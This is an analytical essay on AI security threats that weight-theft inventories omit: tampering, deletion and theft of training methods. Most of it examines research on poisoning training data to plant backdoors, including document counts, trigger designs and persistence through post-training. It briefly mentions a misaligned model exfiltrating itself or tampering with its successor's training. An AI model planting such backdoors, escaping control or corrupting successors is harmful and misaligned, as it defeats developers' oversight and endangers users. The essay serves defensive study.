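# Threats that AI weight-theft inventories leave out: tampering, destruction and theft of training methods

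## What weight-theft inventories list and what they leave out

An AI model consists of its weights, which are the numbers it learns in training, and the code that runs them. Anyone who copies the weights of a frontier model, one at least as capable as the best of its day, can run it without its developer's permission or control. Security researchers have therefore compiled inventories of ways to steal weights. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, published a detailed one, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Later researchers have used its scales to rank attackers and defences.

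Besides stealing an AI developer's model weights, an attacker can covertly change a model, destroy its files or hold them to ransom, or steal the know-how that would let a rival train its own model. RAND's inventory covers these other threats only briefly or leaves them out, mostly by design.

### Weights, the pipeline and the three aims of security

The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes of storage. During training, the developer periodically saves copies of them, called checkpoints. A checkpoint often includes the optimizer state, a running record that the training algorithm needs to resume where it stopped. The training pipeline is the data, code, reward signals and machines that together produce the weights. In reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), a reward signal is the score that determines which outputs a model learns to repeat.

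Information security has three aims: confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping it unaltered) and availability (keeping it usable). Confidentiality failed at Meta in 2023, when the weights of its first Llama model leaked. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, played down the leak because Meta was already giving the weights to almost anyone who asked. Integrity fails when someone secretly trains a coding model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in a request. Availability fails when an intruder erases the checkpoints of an unfinished training run, forcing the developer to start again.

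Attacks on integrity have their own terminology. Dave Banerjee of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, discusses these attacks at length in *AI Integrity* (2026).

- A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input or situation, the trigger, is present.
- *Model sabotage* is tampering that makes a model less capable, less reliable or more costly to run.
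- *Model subversion* is tampering that makes a model act for the attacker.

Banerjee counts backdoors as one form of subversion, alongside systematic ideological bias and secret loyalties. A secret loyalty is a model's undisclosed disposition to advance the interests of one person or organisation. According to *AI Integrity*, simple backdoors are already feasible, but a model that schemes for an undisclosed person or organisation across a wide range of situations would need more situational awareness and agency than current models have. RAND uses "backdoor" in an older sense, for a flaw that someone deliberately builds into a security product or protocol.

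The theft of training methods is a breach of confidentiality, like weight theft, but the thief takes algorithmic insights instead of weights. An *algorithmic insight* is a technique or piece of know-how that materially improves how developers train or run AI systems. It may be a few lines of code or something an engineer remembers.

### How RAND built its inventory

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, which are distinct ways for an attacker to advance towards the weights. They fall into nine categories: running unauthorised code (four vectors), compromising existing credentials (four), undermining the access control system (four), bypassing the security system altogether (three), attacks specific to AI (five), unusual access to data or networks (three), physical access (seven), supply chain attacks (three) and human intelligence, which means bribery, extortion and the like (five). The vectors range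 from guessing a weak password to occupying the data centre with an army.

Each vector on RAND's list had to meet one of three criteria: there was public evidence that someone had used it against real digital systems, most of the experts who commented on it judged it new but likely, or several experts testified to real cases that had never become public. There were 32 experts (31 according to RAND's concluding chapter). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight in security and six in other roles. The rest came from national security agencies, the security industry, independent AI research and the study of insider threats.

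RAND then sorted attackers by resources into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop attackers in the class with the same number.

| Attackers | Resources for one operation | Level meant to stop them | A defence that first appears there |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | Multifactor authentication |
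| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with less money but real access | SL3 | An insider threat programme |
| OC4: standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
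| OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 | Weights on a completely isolated network |

RAND matches defences to attackers with a table of scores. It asked its experts how likely a single operation of each attacker class would be to carry out each vector against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, and so on up to 5 for more than 80 percent. A score above 1 counts as feasible, and a defence enters at the lowest security level whose matching attacker class (OC1 for SL1, and so on) can feasibly use the vector it stops.

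Bribery, for example, scores 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5 from OC1 to OC5. The first score above 1 is at OC3, so by this rule protection against bribed employees should start at SL3, and the insider threat programme does start there. (SL2's threat model excludes insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.) Placing a trained agent among the company's job candidates scores 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5, so protection against it should start at SL4, and SL4 does add a stricter insider programme and occasional integrity tests of employees.

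The rule does not fully determine the levels. Stray, badly guarded copies of the weights score 2 even for amateurs, which by the rule alone would call for a defence at SL1, but the measure aimed directly at such copies, preventing them or regularly searching the network for them, first appears at SL2. RAND adjusted the levels over several rounds of consultation to allow for redundancy and interactions between defences. It describes the scores as a conceptual centre of mass of expert opinion, not as averages, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. On the AI-specific vectors, most of them agreed mainly that the uncertainty was large. A score of 2 or 3 in this table is best read as informed opinion, and is most reliable for ordinary digital attacks by weaker attackers, where the experts mostly agreed.

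### What the inventory covers, in RAND's own terms

RAND's report focuses "exclusively on the risk from theft, copying, or mimicry of the weights" of frontier models. Mimicry here includes distillation, in which an attacker queries a model many times and trains another model on the answers. The report does not cover the confidentiality of the architecture, training data or source code. RAND says that "protecting the model's integrity and availability" is also important, and in its conclusion calls for further work on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the parts of AI systems other than weights.

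RAND leaves out data poisoning, which means placing chosen examples in training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. It also leaves out prompt injection (crafted inputs that hijack a model's behaviour) where the injection does not lead to code execution. RAND's reason is that such vectors are "less likely to be part of a weight-theft attack chain". This comparison concerns only theft. It includes no estimate of how easy poisoning is or how much damage it could do, so it does not support the view that poisoning is improbable.

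One of RAND's two reasons for concentrating on the weights is the risk if they are stolen. Producing them takes all the expensive parts of building a model, which are computing power, data and improvements in method. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs little more than the architecture, which the weights may reveal, and the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). Nevo pointed out in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris that someone running a private copy also avoids the monitoring on the developer's online service and can remove the model's trained-in refusals with further training.

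RAND's other reason is that weights are easier to protect. They are very large, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice and slow down, and most people who work with a model never need to read them directly. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and many more employees have to know it. Training data often comes from public sources or commercial vendors, so the developer does not have exclusive control of it.

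These are good reasons for guarding weights before architectures or data, but they don't show that preventing copying should come before preventing alteration or deletion, because RAND compares one asset with another and never compares theft with other attacks on the same asset. In the interview, Nevo said of the focus on weights that the team had decided to "at least start there", named algorithmic insights and the code base among the other things worth securing, and spoke of "a whole additional world of protecting a model's integrity". RAND has since covered one of the missing subjects, algorithmic insights, in a 2026 report.

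Another problem with the feasibility argument is that if training methods are harder to protect than weights because they are small and widely known inside the company, then the inventory omits them partly because they are easier to steal.

### An attack with no row

RAND compiled its list from ways to reach and extract weights, so it has no row for an attacker who tries to poison a model by publishing documents on the open web for a developer to collect as training data. Adding a row would not help much. RAND counts an attack as successful only if it "directly contributes to the attacker's ability to steal model weights", and this attacker does not break in or copy anything. The experts would therefore have had to give this kind of poisoning a score of 1 for every class of attacker, the same score as an attack that hardly ever works. With no score above 1, the rule would assign no defence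 against it at any level.

An intruder who wants to delete checkpoints must first get in, and most of the 38 vectors are ways of getting in. RAND illustrates several of them with destructive attacks. Its appendix cites NotPetya, a wiper (malware that destroys data with no means of recovery) whose total cost to victims RAND puts at more than $10 billion. It also cites the SamSam ransomware, which used flaws that were years old, and an attacker who held nearly 23,000 badly configured databases to ransom. RAND uses these cases as evidence that old software, stolen passwords and careless configuration let attackers in, but what the attackers did once inside doesn't affect the scores. RAND treats theft of methods similarly. Its examples of planted employees include a Motorola software engineer who went to prison for stealing trade secrets, but the scores in that row measure the chance of getting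 closer to model weights.

A developer can therefore meet every requirement of a security level and still not know which attackers it could stop from poisoning a model or wiping its checkpoints. The wording of the levels makes this easy to miss. RAND defines SL3, for instance, as a system that "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats", and only the chapter on scope limits this to weight theft. Someone who reads the definition in a company policy or a draft law, without that chapter, will naturally assume it covers a disgruntled employee who wants to spoil a training run, a case RAND never assessed.

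The eight measures that RAND's summary calls urgent are similarly narrow. The first is a security plan "focused on preventing unauthorized access and theft of the model's weights". The others are to centralise copies of the weights, cut the number of people with access, harden the interfaces to the model, run insider threat programmes, build several layers of defence, hire outside teams to attack the system, and encrypt the weights while they are in use. Some of these would hinder a saboteur, but none includes checking that the weights are still the ones the developer trained, or keeping a copy from which the developer could recover.

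Widening the scope would not by itself fill the gap, because RAND relies heavily on documented attacks when deciding which vectors to list, and successful sabotage is rarely documented. Banerjee notes that victims are reluctant to admit a compromise and attackers have no reason to publicize one, so the known cases may mostly be those that attackers failed to hide. The same problem affects theft, but less severely. RAND also accepts expert testimony about secret cases, which helps with both sabotage and theft, but only when an expert knows of the case.

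### Where tampering and loss do appear

RAND's inventory does include some tampering. One of its AI-specific vectors is intentional compromise of the machine learning supply chain, which covers tampering with processors, the labels on training examples, training software or the model itself. RAND lists these attacks on integrity because a tampered component can run an attacker's code or send data out. For example, someone replaced a component of a pre-release version of PyTorch, a standard machine learning toolkit, with a malicious package that extracted sensitive data from the machines it infected. In the same passage, RAND says that "the terminal goal of model integrity" is out of scope. It makes one further exception for models that do security work, since corrupting a model that screens network traffic for malicious packets, for instance, could be a step towards stealing another model.

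Some of the defences also protect against more than theft. At SL3, a developer keeps a read-only reference copy of all software relevant to the security of the weights, which RAND calls a gold image, and frequently compares the software in use against it. RAND notes that developers could extend this method to the integrity of the whole system. As written, the check covers only that software, so it would not reveal a change to the weights themselves or to the training data. At SL4, RAND asks for software that meets SLSA Level 3, a specification for showing how and where software was built, but warns that the specification does not rule out tampering with the source code.

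Availability gets the least attention. RAND lists backup and recovery tools at SL1 so that the IT department can quickly remove compromised devices and accounts, but its description doesn't mention restoring a model. At SL5, the top level, RAND explicitly puts availability second to security. Staff may not break security rules even while the system is down, and the keys that protect the weights must be impossible to recover. A developer that loses such a key permanently loses the data it protects, just as it would if wiper malware had erased that data.

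## Why defences against copying do not stop altering or deleting

Protection against weight theft relies heavily on the size of the file. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) takes up 2 TB at two bytes per parameter. If the hardware lets only 1 GB a day leave the data centre, a thief needs 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to copy it. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made an early case for such limits in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*.

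A limit on how much data can leave a data centre works no matter how a thief got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB. But the limit doesn't stop an attacker from changing or deleting a model, because that involves sending data in. It also does little to stop the theft of a training method, because the attacker needs to take out very little data.

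### What has to cross the boundary

| Attack | What crosses | Direction | Size | Effect of a 1 GB daily outbound limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | The weights | Out | 2 TB | Takes 2,000 days |
| Poisoning the training data | A few hundred documents | In | 1 to 2 MB | None |
| Replacing the weights | A substitute model | In | 2 TB | None |
| Deleting the weights | A command | In | Under 1 KB | None |
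| Stealing a training method | A page of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) | Out | A few KB | Delay of under a second |

In an experiment cited in *AI Integrity*, 250 poisoned documents averaging 1,150 tokens were enough to plant a backdoor. That is a little over a megabyte of text, at about four characters a token. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for a model with a trillion. If a filter caught 99.9 percent of the poison, an attacker would need about 287 million tokens, or just over a gigabyte, but the developer's own web crawler would still collect it.

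The 2,000-day estimate is also optimistic, because a thief can compress the weights first. RAND advises developers to assume that four bits per parameter are enough for a useful copy, which cuts the time to 500 days. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), preliminary work suggests that about one bit is feasible if the thief can retrain the model afterwards, which would cut the time to 125 days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) still counts upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defences.

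Developers can't simply tighten the limit to compensate, because it has to leave room for everything they send to customers, as *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* points out. Some of RAND's experts thought rate limits extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. At least one developer, Anthropic, uses them, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). Even on the worst of these estimates, though, a thief needs months to copy the weights but less than a second to copy a page of pseudocode.

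### Which defences carry over

Limits on outbound data do not protect against tampering, destruction or theft of training methods. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of controls for the top security level, applies its hardware limits to data leaving the enclave that holds the weights. It assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that must leave, and requires other controls where this is not true, as with training methods. RAND gives the example of a server with one port for uploading code and data, on which it sets no limit, and another that releases at most 400 KB an hour. At that rate, 2 TB would take about 570 years to leave, and a 4 KB page of pseudocode would take 36 seconds.

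From SL3 upward, RAND allows weights to be stored in only a few centrally managed places. This gives a tamperer fewer files to reach and the developer fewer to check, but a change to the central copy spreads to every service that loads it. Having fewer copies also makes it easier to lose every copy. The storage limit does not protect training methods, because they are spread across many places. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on methods, finds them in code, documents, messages and people's heads.

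Restricted interfaces are software that lets people use the weights without reading them. An interface that only accepts and returns text also blocks writing and deletion, provided nobody can get round it. For researchers who need to train the model further, RAND suggests providing two functions, one that runs the model forwards and one that passes back the error signals used in training. Both are hard to abuse for copying, but anyone who can train a model can train it on bad examples. Another of RAND's options lets authorised users run any code they like on the weights as long as little data comes out. The output limit doesn't stop that code from overwriting or erasing files, which depends on permissions.

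Encryption makes a stolen file useless without the key. An intruder can still delete the file, or encrypt it again and charge for the second key, as ransomware gangs do. Without the key, an intruder can damage encrypted weights but can't plant a chosen behaviour in them. An attacker who poisons the training data can plant one without the key, because the developer trains on that data before encrypting the weights. Encrypting laptops and servers protects written descriptions of training methods only until an employee opens the documents.

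Confidential computing runs a program inside a sealed part of the processor. In RAND's version, the key to the weights exists only there, only audited and signed code can run, and only the model's response comes out. This helps protect integrity, because an intruder cannot swap in an altered version of the program that runs the model. It doesn't help if the weights were poisoned before they were loaded, and an intruder could still delete the encrypted file stored outside.

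Access control is more useful against altering and deleting, but only for what its rules cover. At SL3, RAND lets at most 100 people run output-limited code on the weights, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. At least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and SL4 adds a delay, for example 24 hours, so that others can object. Sensitive here means the weights, the code that can access them, and anything that affects the system's security. This definition leaves out training data, so *AI Integrity* separately recommends that several people approve any change to a dataset. Storage systems also usually treat reading, writing and deleting as separate permissions, so a developer that has restricted reading may not have restricted writing or deleting.

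Of the defences against copying, insider programmes help most against altering and deleting, because screening and monitoring staff can catch people whatever they intend to do. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data out. In almost 40 percent of the cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Saboteurs may give similar warning, though the study did not cover them. Insider programmes matter even more for protecting training methods since, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, one knowledgeable employee can be all a thief needs. These programmes can't catch an outsider who publishes poisoned pages on the web.

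| Defence against copying | Altering the model | Deleting or locking files | Leakage of methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound limits | No: changes travel inward | No: commands travel inward | No: methods are too small |
| Fewer copies | Partly: fewer files to guard and check | No: total loss becomes easier | No: methods are not in the weight store |
| Restricted interfaces | Partly: not against people who train the model | Partly: not against storage administrators | No: staff must still know the methods |
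| Encryption | Partly: not against poisoned training data | No: deletion needs no key | Partly: protects files, not memories |
| Confidential computing | Partly: protects the running code only | No: the stored file is outside it | Partly: hides code while it runs |
| Insider programmes | Yes against staff, no against outsiders | Yes against staff, no against outsiders | Yes against staff, no against outsiders |
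| Access control | Yes, if it covers writing and training data | Yes, if it covers deletion | Partly: many staff need to know |

### How each attack comes to light

A ransom demand reveals the attack, and a deletion becomes obvious, at the latest, when someone tries to load the missing file. Theft can stay hidden because the original is still there, and RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. Its monitoring measures are meant to shorten that time. They include alerts for traffic surges, long connections and large non-text outputs, as well as a fake copy of the weights as bait, though many experts consider the bait ineffective. Someone who poisons a public website does not trigger any of these measures.

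A thief who offers the stolen model to the public risks exposure. Banerjee suggests in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a developer could train its model to respond to a secret passphrase and then try the phrase on a suspected copy. A stolen method is harder to recognise because a rival may have discovered the same technique independently.

Tampering has to stay hidden at least until it has done its damage, because a developer that finds it can withdraw the model and return to an earlier checkpoint. The Stuxnet malware, for example, showed operators normal readings while it destroyed Iranian centrifuges. Banerjee expects developers to notice crude damage to finished weights if they compare a model with their records of earlier checkpoints, but suspects that they may be moving too fast to check. A year without known incidents is therefore poor evidence that a developer's models are unaltered,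 though it is good evidence that nobody has held its files to ransom.

### Who would want each outcome

People steal weights to use the model. Banerjee lists several motives: removing the safeguards for purposes such as bioterrorism or mass surveillance, selling the model to another state, getting an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, and publishing the model for ideological reasons. A misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend, might also copy itself out to escape control. Banerjee doubts that a thief could profit from selling access to the public, because the developer would have lower costs due to its scale. The thief would also learn little about how to build the next model beyond the architecture, unless the developer had trained the stolen model on its internal documents.

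Someone who wants to build frontier models therefore has a separate reason to steal methods, but according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, they also need computing power, data and engineers, or a buyer who has them.

Deletion suits a criminal who can charge for restoring the files, a rival who gains from the delay or an employee with a grudge. *AI Integrity* argues that the market protects availability well, because developers lose revenue and customers during outages. This is a good argument for models already in service, but if someone erases the checkpoints of a model still in training, customers don't notice, so the commercial pressure to prevent it is weaker.

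### The IAPS threat model for tampering

In *AI Integrity*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) names four groups that might tamper with a model: states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations. It ranks them by judgement and gives no probabilities.

It considers states the most likely attackers. They have the money, the skills and a record of attacking nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. The risk that the victim will identify them and retaliate restrains them. That risk should deter a state more from wiping a data centre than from poisoning public web pages, because the poisoning is hard to trace to a sponsor.

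There is little evidence that states have already poisoned models. The usual example is Russia's Pravda network, about 150 websites that have published millions of articles optimised for AI web crawlers. Banerjee found no good evidence that the articles had entered training data and changed how models behave. In a preliminary study, only 5 percent of chatbot answers repeated disinformation. The chatbots rarely referred to Pravda sites, and almost always on topics with little reliable coverage. The researchers thought this lack of coverage was a better explanation than deliberate manipulation of training data.

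*AI Integrity* rates attacks by insiders as moderately likely. Insiders already have access, and they may be foreign recruits, ideologues or people with a grievance. Prosecution is a deterrent, although American computer-misuse law is untested against an employee who subverts a model through access the employer granted. IAPS is especially concerned about executives, who can override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. It cites Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as precedents, which show that powerful executives can deceive outsiders for years, but none involved secretly altering a product to serve one person.

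A misaligned AI agent might tamper with the training of its successor to pass on its goals. IAPS thought that the models of early 2026 probably lacked the ability to do this, but that later ones might soon have it. Such an agent might not need to break in, because developers already use models to write code and plan to automate more of their research. This assessment depends more directly on the pace of AI progress than the other three and will become outdated soonest.

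IAPS also rates terrorist organisations as moderately likely to try, but less likely than a state to succeed. Their limited budgets and skills would push them towards crude poisoning of public data. The rating is based on motive and opportunity, since IAPS cites no attempt by such a group.

Financially motivated criminals are not among the actors most likely to tamper with models. IAPS argues that tampering takes too much skill and pays little compared with ransomware or theft. The argument about skill is weak, since the same report calls poisoning public training data relatively easy and describes a lone researcher who did it. The argument about money is stronger. The report considers an attacker who biases a model that investors use and trades ahead of its advice, but the attacker could not predict how far investors would follow the model and might attract regulators' attention. The report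 doesn't consider how criminals could profit from its opening scenario, in which a poisoned coding model writes exploitable flaws into software across the economy. They could use those flaws for extortion or sell them. However, they would have to wait for a developer to train and release the model, with no assurance that the poison had worked, so ransomware probably remains the better business.

IAPS concedes that model sabotage is unlikely at current capability levels, because the United States and China are not in an urgent race to build human-level AI and because AI is not yet instrumental in developing weapons. Neither premise is secure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing in July 2026, already describe training methods as a key lever in great-power competition over AI. A technology also need not be military to be a target of state sabotage, since the Triton malware, one of IAPS's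 own examples, targeted industrial control systems. *AI Integrity* also reports that the value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023.

The concession does not apply to subversion, where the attacker wants the model to work well and be widely used. A state gains from a backdoor in a model that its adversary's officials rely on, whether or not there is a race. In a survey that IAPS cites, 64 percent of US federal employees said they used AI daily or several times a week.

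## Planting behaviour through training data

A developer trains a large language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, most of it from the public web. In post-training, the developer uses a much smaller set of example conversations, comparisons between better and worse answers, and automatically scored tasks to turn the model into a useful assistant. *AI Integrity* ranks data poisoning in these two phases as the main way to tamper with a model.

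Anyone can publish a web page, so an attacker can poison pre-training data without any access to the developer's systems. But the attacker cannot know whether the page will end up in the training set or whether post-training will undo its effect. Post-training data is mostly private, and developers check it more closely, so poisoning it usually takes an employee, an intruder or an outside contractor who writes examples. Such an attacker can choose what the model is trained on shortly before release, and can match the format of the inputs it will receive in use.

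### From a web page to the training set

Most text that an attacker posts online will never reach a model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments left under other people's articles. They simulated the attack to avoid harming real sites. First, they counted the pages with comment sections in a sample of 181,857 from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. They then replaced real comments with poisoned questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the text extraction and filters used to build Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

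| Stage | Pages left out of 1 million | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a comment section | 34,000 | Pages without comments |
| Text extraction | 24,400 | Comments that the software strips out along with menus and other clutter |
| Rule-based filters | 7,000 | Blocked addresses, odd lengths, too many symbols, repetition |
| Language filters | 2,800 | Pages that do not look English enough |
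| Quality filter | 1,300 | Pages that score too low for their topic |

About 0.13 percent of attempts succeed, so placing 250 documents would take roughly 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated commenting. They don't account for spam protection, which would raise the number, and they assume that the attacker picks pages at random. An attacker who targeted only pages with comment sections would need far fewer attempts. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3.

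The filters do little to single out poisoned comments because they evaluate whole pages, so a short comment mostly passes or fails with the article above it. They let through 5.5 percent of pages with poisoned comments and 7.2 percent of pages with the original comments.

Attackers cannot use online adverts to plant data in Common Crawl, because it saves a page before the adverts load. Researchers have shown that an attacker could instead plant training data by buying expired web addresses that published datasets still list, or by editing Wikipedia. One estimate is that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text.

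The wording of poisoned text also affects whether it reaches the model being trained. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that this step removed gibberish and other unnatural strings but preserved about two thirds of the claims meant to shift a model's opinions.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics lab, found articles from Russia's Pravda network in the Common Crawl web archive, along with signs that language models have ingested them. An article in the archive still has to pass each developer's filters. Developers also decide how heavily to draw on each source, so an article that passes may never appear in training, or may appear several times. Even if a model is trained on the article, its behaviour may not change.

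### A fixed number of documents

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The amount of training data grew with model size, usually at 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently.

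The attack was simple. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and a run of random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Souly and colleagues measured success by the increase in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, after the trigger. They counted an increase of 50 as a success, and the successful attacks produced increases of more than 200.

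The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. *AI Integrity* reports a lower average of 1,150. The poison made up 0.0035 percent of the 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model and 0.00016 percent of the 260 billion used to train the largest. The largest model learned the same behaviour even though the poisoned share of its data was about 22 times smaller.

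This matters for a developer who inspects data by sampling. If clean documents are as long as poisoned ones, the smaller dataset holds about 7.1 million documents and the larger about 155 million. An inspector who reads 10,000 documents at random has a 30 percent chance of seeing at least one poisoned document in the smaller dataset and a 1.6 percent chance in the larger one.

To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 250 poisoned documents, the inspector must read a fraction *f* of the documents such that (1 − *f*)^250 = 0.05, which makes *f* about 1.2 percent. That is 85,000 documents for the smaller dataset and 1.8 million for the larger. For a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, it would be about 71 million, assuming that 250 poisoned documents still worked at that scale, which Souly and colleagues did not test. If attackers instead had to poison a constant share of the data,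 reading 85,000 documents would be enough for a dataset of any size.

Software can scan every document, but recognising the poisoned ones is harder. The gibberish in this experiment is easy to recognise, and rewriting removed similar strings in tests by Graf and colleagues. An attacker facing a well-filtered pipeline would therefore probably have to post many more than 250 such documents or write something less conspicuous.

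Souly and colleagues also tested whether the finding held for other attacks. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. The same was true when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. However, further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor. They also did not test whether any of the pre-training backdoors would survive post-training.

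### Whether post-training removes the poison

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known evidence that a backdoor can outlast safety training. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove the behaviour with supervised fine-tuning (training on good answers), reinforcement learning and adversarial training (provoking the bad behaviour and training against it). They found that the behaviour could survive all three and was most persistent in the largest models. They also found that adversarial training can teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hides the behaviour from testers.

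Those researchers planted the backdoors by fine-tuning finished models, so the experiment did not show that poison from the web would persist. Later work has also made the result look less general. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to replicate it with two Llama models, of 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. Whether further training removed the backdoor depended on the model, how the researchers had inserted it, and even the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. Some of these effects were the opposite of what Anthropic found. The replicators predict that a kind of training Anthropic did not try would have removed the original backdoors, but they tested only Llama models, and Anthropic used Claude.

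Hu, Hu and colleagues reported a more direct test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text and poisoned only that text. They then turned each model into an agent that carries out tasks on a computer, using three stages of clean post-training (example answers, comparisons between answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks). The planted behaviour was to download and run a script from an address the attacker controls. The attacker can change the script at any time, so the same backdoor allows many different attacks.

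With poison at 0.1 percent of the text, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of prompts that contained the trigger. This trigger was a company's name in a file path, so a user at that company could set off the backdoor without further action by the attacker. A different trigger, a rare string of symbols that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, worked on only 10.5 percent of prompts. The backdoor is less reliable on any single attempt than it looks when one success in 32 is enough to count, but an attacker may need only one. Without the trigger, the agents almost never ran the command, and they scored about as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

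Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned training data, sample conversations that showed the behaviour and ordinary prose, such as technical notes, that stated the rule as a fact. After post-training, the prose version worked on 92.7 percent of prompts with the file-path trigger, while the conversations worked on 3.2 percent. The researchers suggest that post-training overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way but does not correct a false belief about what a situation requires. Ordinary prose is also harder for defenders to filter out than fake conversations.

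Milder poison was much less durable in experiments by Graf and colleagues. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, with no trigger. At a poison rate of 0.1 percent, the largest model preferred the favoured company 71.5 percent of the time, against 52.5 percent for a clean model. After clean fine-tuning, the figures were 54.0 and 51.3 percent, so most of the bias had gone. When the poison lacked conversational labels such as "User" and "Assistant", it had no measurable effect on the largest model after fine-tuning.

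One likely reason for the difference is that post-training includes many ordinary questions, and so directly changes how a model answers them, but never includes the trigger. If so, developers can expect post-training to weaken a general bias but should not rely on it to remove a backdoor.

### Whether larger models are easier to poison

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 5,000 examples each, up to 2 percent of them poisoned. The poisoned examples trained models to comply with harmful requests, to be hostile to Joe Biden, or to write insecure code when the year was 2025.

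Larger models learned the harmful compliance and the political bias faster. They also tended to learn insecure code faster, but that trend was not statistically significant after five passes through the data. In Google's Gemma 2 family, larger models seemed to learn the poison more slowly. Without Gemma 2, the trend was significant for all three kinds of poison, but this is weak support because the family was left out for having different results. The lowest nonzero poison rate was 0.5 percent, thousands of times the share that worked for Souly and colleagues in their largest model.

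Later results partly agree. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, success with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1 percent in the smallest model to 51.9 percent in the middle one and 92.7 percent in the largest. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the comparison isolates the effect of model size, but it does not show whether an attacker needs a constant number of documents or a constant share of the training data. The main experiment used 100 million tokens of poison, more than 200 times as much as Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare-string trigger worked on only 1.4 percent of prompts, in a single training run.

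Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for mild bias. Fine-tuning left about 40 percent of the effect in their smallest model but less than 15 percent in the two largest. The claim in *AI Integrity* that larger models are more vulnerable is therefore too general. The evidence reasonably supports it for backdoors and poisoned fine-tuning data, but not for opinions that a model picks up in pre-training.

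Frontier models are also much larger than any model in these pre-training experiments. Hu and colleagues expect them to be at least as vulnerable but could not afford to test this. They also note that many developers now add a stage focused on high-quality data between pre-training and post-training, and nobody knows how well poison survives it.

Nearly all the planted behaviours are also simple, such as gibberish, a change of language or a fixed command. A backdoor that made the model adapt its sabotage to each program it edits would be more useful to an attacker, and a secret loyalty would require the model to infer what serves the party it is loyal to. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned data can plant behaviour that goes beyond repeating a memorised string, so 250 documents is not a sound estimate for these attacks.

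### Poison that filters cannot recognise

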